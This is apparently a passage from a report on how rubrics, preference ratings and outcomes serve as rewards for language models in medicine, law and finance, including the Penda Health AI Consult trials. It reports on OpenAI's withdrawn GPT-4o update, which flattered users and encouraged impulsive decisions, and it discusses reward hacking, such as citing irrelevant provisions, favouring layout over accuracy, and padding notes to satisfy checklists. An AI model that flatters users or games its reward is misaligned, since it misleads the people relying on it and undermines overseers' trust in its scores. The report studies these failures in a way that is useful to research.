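The example for the first kind of error looks more like an error in the rubric. The criterion required a report to describe the formation of an ylide, a reactive chemical intermediate, as a substitution reaction. The judge rejected a report that described it as the removal of a proton. Textbook chemistry supports the report, since substitution produces a salt and a base then removes a proton from it to form the ylide. Rubrics by highly qualified authors can therefore contain mistakes in other fields as well as in medicine.

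A rubric can also penalise caution. When Wang and colleagues removed the source documents from the prompts, the finance score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 60.9 to 43.4 per cent. Models often asked for the missing figures, as an accountant should, but such a reply earns few points under a rubric written for a finished report.

### The latest scores

In November 2025, the best PRBench scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of the questions, they were 0.39 and 0.37. Web search raised o3's score on the harder legal questions from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26. Akyürek and colleagues attribute such losses to models relying on what they found instead of giving a coherent answer. On ProfBench, GPT-5 had the highest overall score in 2025, at 65.9 per cent, and scored about 64 per cent in finance.

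Newer models probably do better. *Prbench Legal*, a ranking by the aggregator AnotherWrapper, listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first in October 2026, with 57.6 per cent. This figure is second-hand, and it would be much less impressive if it came from the full set rather than the harder half.

Models also struggle to follow written rules through a long task. Surge AI, the data company behind the tax benchmark *DAYJOB*, also runs HANDBOOK.md, which tests whether a model follows company policy while using office software. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has the highest score, at 52.3 per cent.

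### Comparing whole pieces of work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used preference-based grading instead in *GDPval*. They collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and financial analysis. For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the same occupation compared a model's finished work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

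GDPval scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders, defined as 1 minus the difference between their scores, averaged 71 per cent, about the same as among InstructGPT's contractors. Two graders choosing independently at random would average at least 50 per cent on this measure, so the experts achieved at most 42 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. PRBench's kappa of 0.589 is higher, but it measures agreement on single criteria, whereas GDPval's graders had to weigh everything in a document at once.

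An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time. It did worse on work by the more capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favour their own answers. The ProfBench judge is also an OpenAI model, but its leniency towards o3 differed by only half a percentage point from its leniency towards two rivals. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the separate criteria. Comparing the two projects only weakly supports that explanation, since they also used different tasks and judge models.

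Appearance affected the overall judgements, as style does in medicine. Graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons, the best result of any model. It stood out for layout and formatting. GPT-5 was notable for its accuracy and lost mainly on formatting. Instructing GPT-5 to check its documents for visual faults, among other things, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to score a tidy spreadsheet above a correct one, although a client may reasonably care about layout.

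A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Other experts reviewed the work with which GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3 per cent of it as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Most of the rest was usable or merely poor, and in 23 per cent of ratings the reviewer thought the model's work was better after all. A preference dataset would count all these losses equally. Suppose that an ordinary loss costs $361, the team's average estimate for having a professional do the task, and a catastrophic one costs $100,000. Then 100 losses would cost about $335,000, including $300,000 for the three catastrophic ones.

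Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks newer models on tasks like these by Elo rating, which is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. On the usual Elo scale, this nine-point lead means Opus would win 51 per cent of comparisons between the two. These ratings compare models only with each other, so they do not show whether a professional would accept the work.

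### Training experiments in finance and law

Few training experiments in these fields isolate the effect of the reward. In finance, *Fin-R1* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was first trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and then trained with GRPO on rewards for format and correct answers. The FinQA benchmark tests calculations based on company reports, and ConvFinQA tests such calculations in conversations.

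| Stage | FinQA | ConvFinQA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 66% |
| After imitation | 73% | 81% |
| After reinforcement learning | 76% | 85% |

Most of the gain came from imitation. The reward also relied partly on a larger Qwen model, which judged correctness because text matching can mark correct answers wrong.

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee and colleagues (2025) turned court judgments into trees of the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions, then used the trees as rubrics to check whether a model had found the issues and decided them correctly. Reinforcement learning with these rubrics made the model's conclusions more accurate but led it to cover fewer issues. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, completeness rose and correctness fell. Which quality suffers may therefore depend on what a rubric rewards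 most.

Neither experiment compared its reward with the preferences of lawyers or financial professionals. There is even less evidence on rewarding tax calculations or correct citations. A model could easily exploit a check that only confirms that cited provisions exist by adding real but irrelevant ones, such as Section 355 of the tax code, which covers companies that split off a subsidiary. PRBench's guidance for rubric writers suggests deducting points for discussing Section 355 where it is irrelevant, but this works only if someone foresees that mistake.

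### Four differences between the fields

| | Medicine | Law | Finance and tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone observe the outcome? | Often, but not what another treatment would have done | Rarely, since most disputes settle before judgment | Prices are visible, but luck affects them, and few tax returns face an audit |
| How often do the rules change? | When experts revise a guideline | With any new statute or ruling, and by jurisdiction | Many tax thresholds change every year |
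| How far do experts agree? (macro-F1) | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.81, with finance | 0.81, with law |
| Who bears an error? | The patient | The client, and sometimes the lawyer | The client, investors or the firm |

Outcomes can correct a faulty score. A laboratory result may expose a wrong diagnosis within days, but if nobody audits the engineer's company, its $63,000 tax bill looks correct whether or not her salary was reasonable. Financial forecasts have visible outcomes, but it takes many of them to tell skill from luck. An adviser whose yes-or-no forecasts are right 55 per cent of the time would need about 400 forecasts for that accuracy to be two standard errors above guessing.

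A program can track changes in the law more easily when they concern numbers. A developer can store each year's tax thresholds with their dates, as with revised medical scores. A legal standard, however, can change while its wording stays the same. US tax law has referred to "a reasonable allowance for salaries" for about a century, but judges have changed how they decide what is reasonable. A program that compares a quotation with the statute would not detect that change.

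The type of harm affects which errors a developer should penalise most. Money can often compensate a client for a wrong tax bill, and a professional's insurer may pay, whereas a patient may not recover from a wrong dose. But some legal errors are just as hard to undo, such as missing the deadline for an appeal. A program can check that deadline if it has the right date and jurisdiction, and an answer that gets it wrong should score zero, even if the rest of its advice is good.

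## Deployed systems and field trials

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the reward and could repeat the training. Deployed systems provide weaker evidence about causes because companies often change several things at once and publish few details. But these systems show how real users react to a model, and a few studies have followed patients after they left the clinic.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

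On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

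OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who give a thumbs-up rate one answer instead of choosing between two, but as with a preference, they give an overall judgement without reasons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

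Invented numbers can illustrate how this happens. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.3 and 0.8. If the ratings have half the weight of the primary signal, the frank answer leads by 1.15 to 1.00. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 1.4 to 1.3, and the policy learns to flatter even though the primary signal still scores the frank answer higher. In its posts, OpenAI did not give the real weights or describe the primary signal, so the incident does not show whether a rule-based reward would have prevented the problem.

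Neither OpenAI's offline evaluations nor its live A/B tests detected the sycophancy. The offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used, so the tests were a poor check on that reward.

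Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It still considers thumbs ratings often useful and did not promise to stop using them.

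Outside evidence supports OpenAI's description of the behaviour but not its explanation. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports users' complaints that the model had become too obsequious, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model endorsing harmful ideas. Willison (2025), an independent developer, found OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage, but he did not test OpenAI's account. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The explanation is plausible, since raters in other studies also favoured agreement, but confirming it would require retraining the model without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

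### How developers grade health answers

Rubric scores tend to favour longer answers, so OpenAI now reports HealthBench scores adjusted for length. LLM Reference's *HealthBench*, a page on an independent tracker, lists one such score from the GPT-5.6 preview's system card, the developer's description of its tests of the model. The raw score was 55.6, with an average answer length of 1,764 characters. The adjusted score was 57.0, so the adjustment can raise scores for models that write short answers as well as lower them for models that write long ones.

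A length adjustment discourages only additions that earn fewer points than it deducts. Suppose a simple formula deducts one point for every extra 500 characters. Adding a 400-character paragraph, which loses 0.8 points, would still raise the score if the paragraph met a criterion worth 3 points, even if the patient didn't need it, but would lower the score if it earned only half a point. The formula would also penalise an important warning that the rubric omits, because the warning would add length without earning any points.

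HealthBench Professional, the smaller set based on clinicians' queries, also uses length-adjusted scores. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first with 60.5 on LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* page, which ranks only three models.

According to Optometry Times (2026), OpenAI reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.4 in its ChatGPT for Clinicians product scored higher on this benchmark than the base GPT-5.4, other companies' models and physicians' written answers. OpenAI created the benchmark and sells GPT-5.4. The comparison with physicians has the same weakness as the Chinese comparison, since doctors may lose points for leaving out what they consider unnecessary.

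### What developers disclose about medical rewards

A HealthBench score doesn't show how the developer trained the model. If the developer used similar rubrics in training, part of the score reflects training for that kind of test.

In its second post on GPT-4o, OpenAI lists its reward signals only in general terms: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published description of how its models should behave, and whether users like them. The post describes no signals specific to medicine and does not explain who or what scores health answers, which rules apply or how much weight each signal has. It mentions testing answers about health and suicide before a launch, but those tests check the finished model and are not rewards.

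Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that OpenAI says it does not train models on conversations in the clinician product. If so, training cannot reward models for flattering doctors in those conversations, but it also cannot use the doctors' corrections. The statement does not cover which rewards were used to train the model before clinicians began using it.

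Baichuan has published details of its medical models, including which training stages use rules, rubrics or a reward model. However, its report on Baichuan-M1 does not give an error rate for the rules, so a hospital cannot judge how often training rewarded a wrong answer.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried both fixed rules and a language model to check its clinicians' work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added decision trees for some common conditions to its electronic records. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines rose from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within 12 months. The 40 per cent is a national baseline, and Penda was making other improvements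 at the same time, so the rules may not account for the whole rise. The rules were also narrow, and serious gaps remained in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment.

Penda then built AI Consult, which works during the visit:

1. The clinician fills in a field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to the next.
2. GPT-4o reads the record so far, with a prompt that includes local guidelines and examples.
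3. It returns green for no concern, yellow for advice or red for a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.
4. The clinician decides what to do, and any change triggers another check.

Penda did not fine-tune GPT-4o for AI Consult, so the tool has no medical training reward of its own. A study of AI Consult therefore tests how well grades predict patients' health but does not compare training rewards.

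From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, which began after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. Its error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the reported reductions.

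| Part of the visit | Error rate without and with AI Consult | Reduction, rated by physicians | Reduction, rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28%, 19% | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Tests ordered | 35%, 31% | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 35%, 29% | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 57%, 50% | 12.7% | 21.5% |

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, far below the 0.589 that lawyers and finance experts reached on single criteria. This makes the error rates uncertain but should not favour either group, because the physicians did not know which visits involved the tool.

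A more serious problem is that the raters could judge only what clinicians wrote down. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where a question that a clinician asked but didn't record can look like one that was never asked. Some of the gain may therefore reflect better records instead of better care. Korom and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's estimates may have been larger because clinicians had revised their notes in response to one language model before another graded them.

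AI Consult is a kind of verifier. The physicians found a treatment error in 68.1 per cent of visits where its last verdict on treatment was red, 54.0 per cent where it was yellow and 33.6 per cent where it was green, so by their standard about a third of the treatment plans it passed were false positives. For the choice of tests, the colours did not predict errors, and the error rate was about 30 per cent for each.

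Eight days after a visit, Penda called patients to ask how they felt, but only about 40 per cent answered. Of those, 3.8 per cent in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Penda also reviewed 12 reports of possible harm and found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group, and in both cases the tool had produced red alerts. The tool was set to hide them from the clinician in one case, and in the other it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

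OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Penda coached clinicians to act on alerts and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, so the results measure the combined effect of the tool and these efforts.

### A randomised trial of the same tool

A separate trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, began in April 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms, and experts decided which patients met it. The clinicians received no extra incentives to use the tool.

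| Outcome | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis, rated by experts | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan, rated by experts | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| High patient satisfaction | – | – | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |

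In the first row, failures were slightly more common with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. The two results can differ because the adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians, and the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI Consult group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the decrease in the adjusted odds, not in the failure rate. Both the raw and adjusted results are compatible with no effect.

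The experts' ratings of 2,000 visits, by contrast, clearly favoured the tool. They also reviewed its advice in 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8 per cent of it mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases. In 71.6 per cent, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was not justified. Low uptake may be one reason the better ratings did not lead to clearly better outcomes.

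Agweyu and colleagues give other possible reasons. Penda's care was already fairly good, clinicians in the same building may have shared what they learned from the tool, and 14 days may be too short to see some benefits. The trial also covered only one private network in and around Nairobi.

### When better ratings don't change outcomes

The trial doesn't show that the experts' ratings were wrong. Most patients in primary care recover even if their treatment is imperfect, so better decisions may prevent few failures. Suppose treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients and treatment errors cause four of those failures. Reducing treatment errors by 13 per cent, as in the earlier study, would then prevent about half a failure per 1,000 patients. The trial could only narrow the effect to between 13 fewer failures and one more. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that detecting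 a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Rare outcomes also make a poor training reward. GRPO needs differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If the outcomes of eight similar patients could be used to score eight answers, and each patient had a 2 per cent chance of treatment failure, all eight would do well 85 per cent of the time and the model would learn nothing from them. Developers therefore have to train on ratings of answer quality, whether based on rules or preferences, and the link between those ratings and patients' health remains uncertain.

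Preference-based grades depend on who does the rating. Experts noticed the better diagnoses and treatment plans, but patients were equally satisfied in both groups. In the first Penda study, 7.9 per cent of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients may judge care partly by whether they get the medicines they feel they need. They made this comparison after seeing the data, and the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. But if their explanation is right, a reward based on patients' loyalty would favour unnecessary prescriptions, much as the thumbs ratings probably favoured flattery.

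A model trained with rule-based scoring may learn to write complete notes that satisfy a checklist without helping anyone. But researchers can test each criterion separately against outcomes. For example, they could compare treatment failures among patients whose notes did and did not include a follow-up plan, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. If the plan made no difference in a large enough group, developers could reduce its weight. Researchers can test a single preference score only as a whole, so a weak link with outcomes would not show which of the raters' habits to correct.
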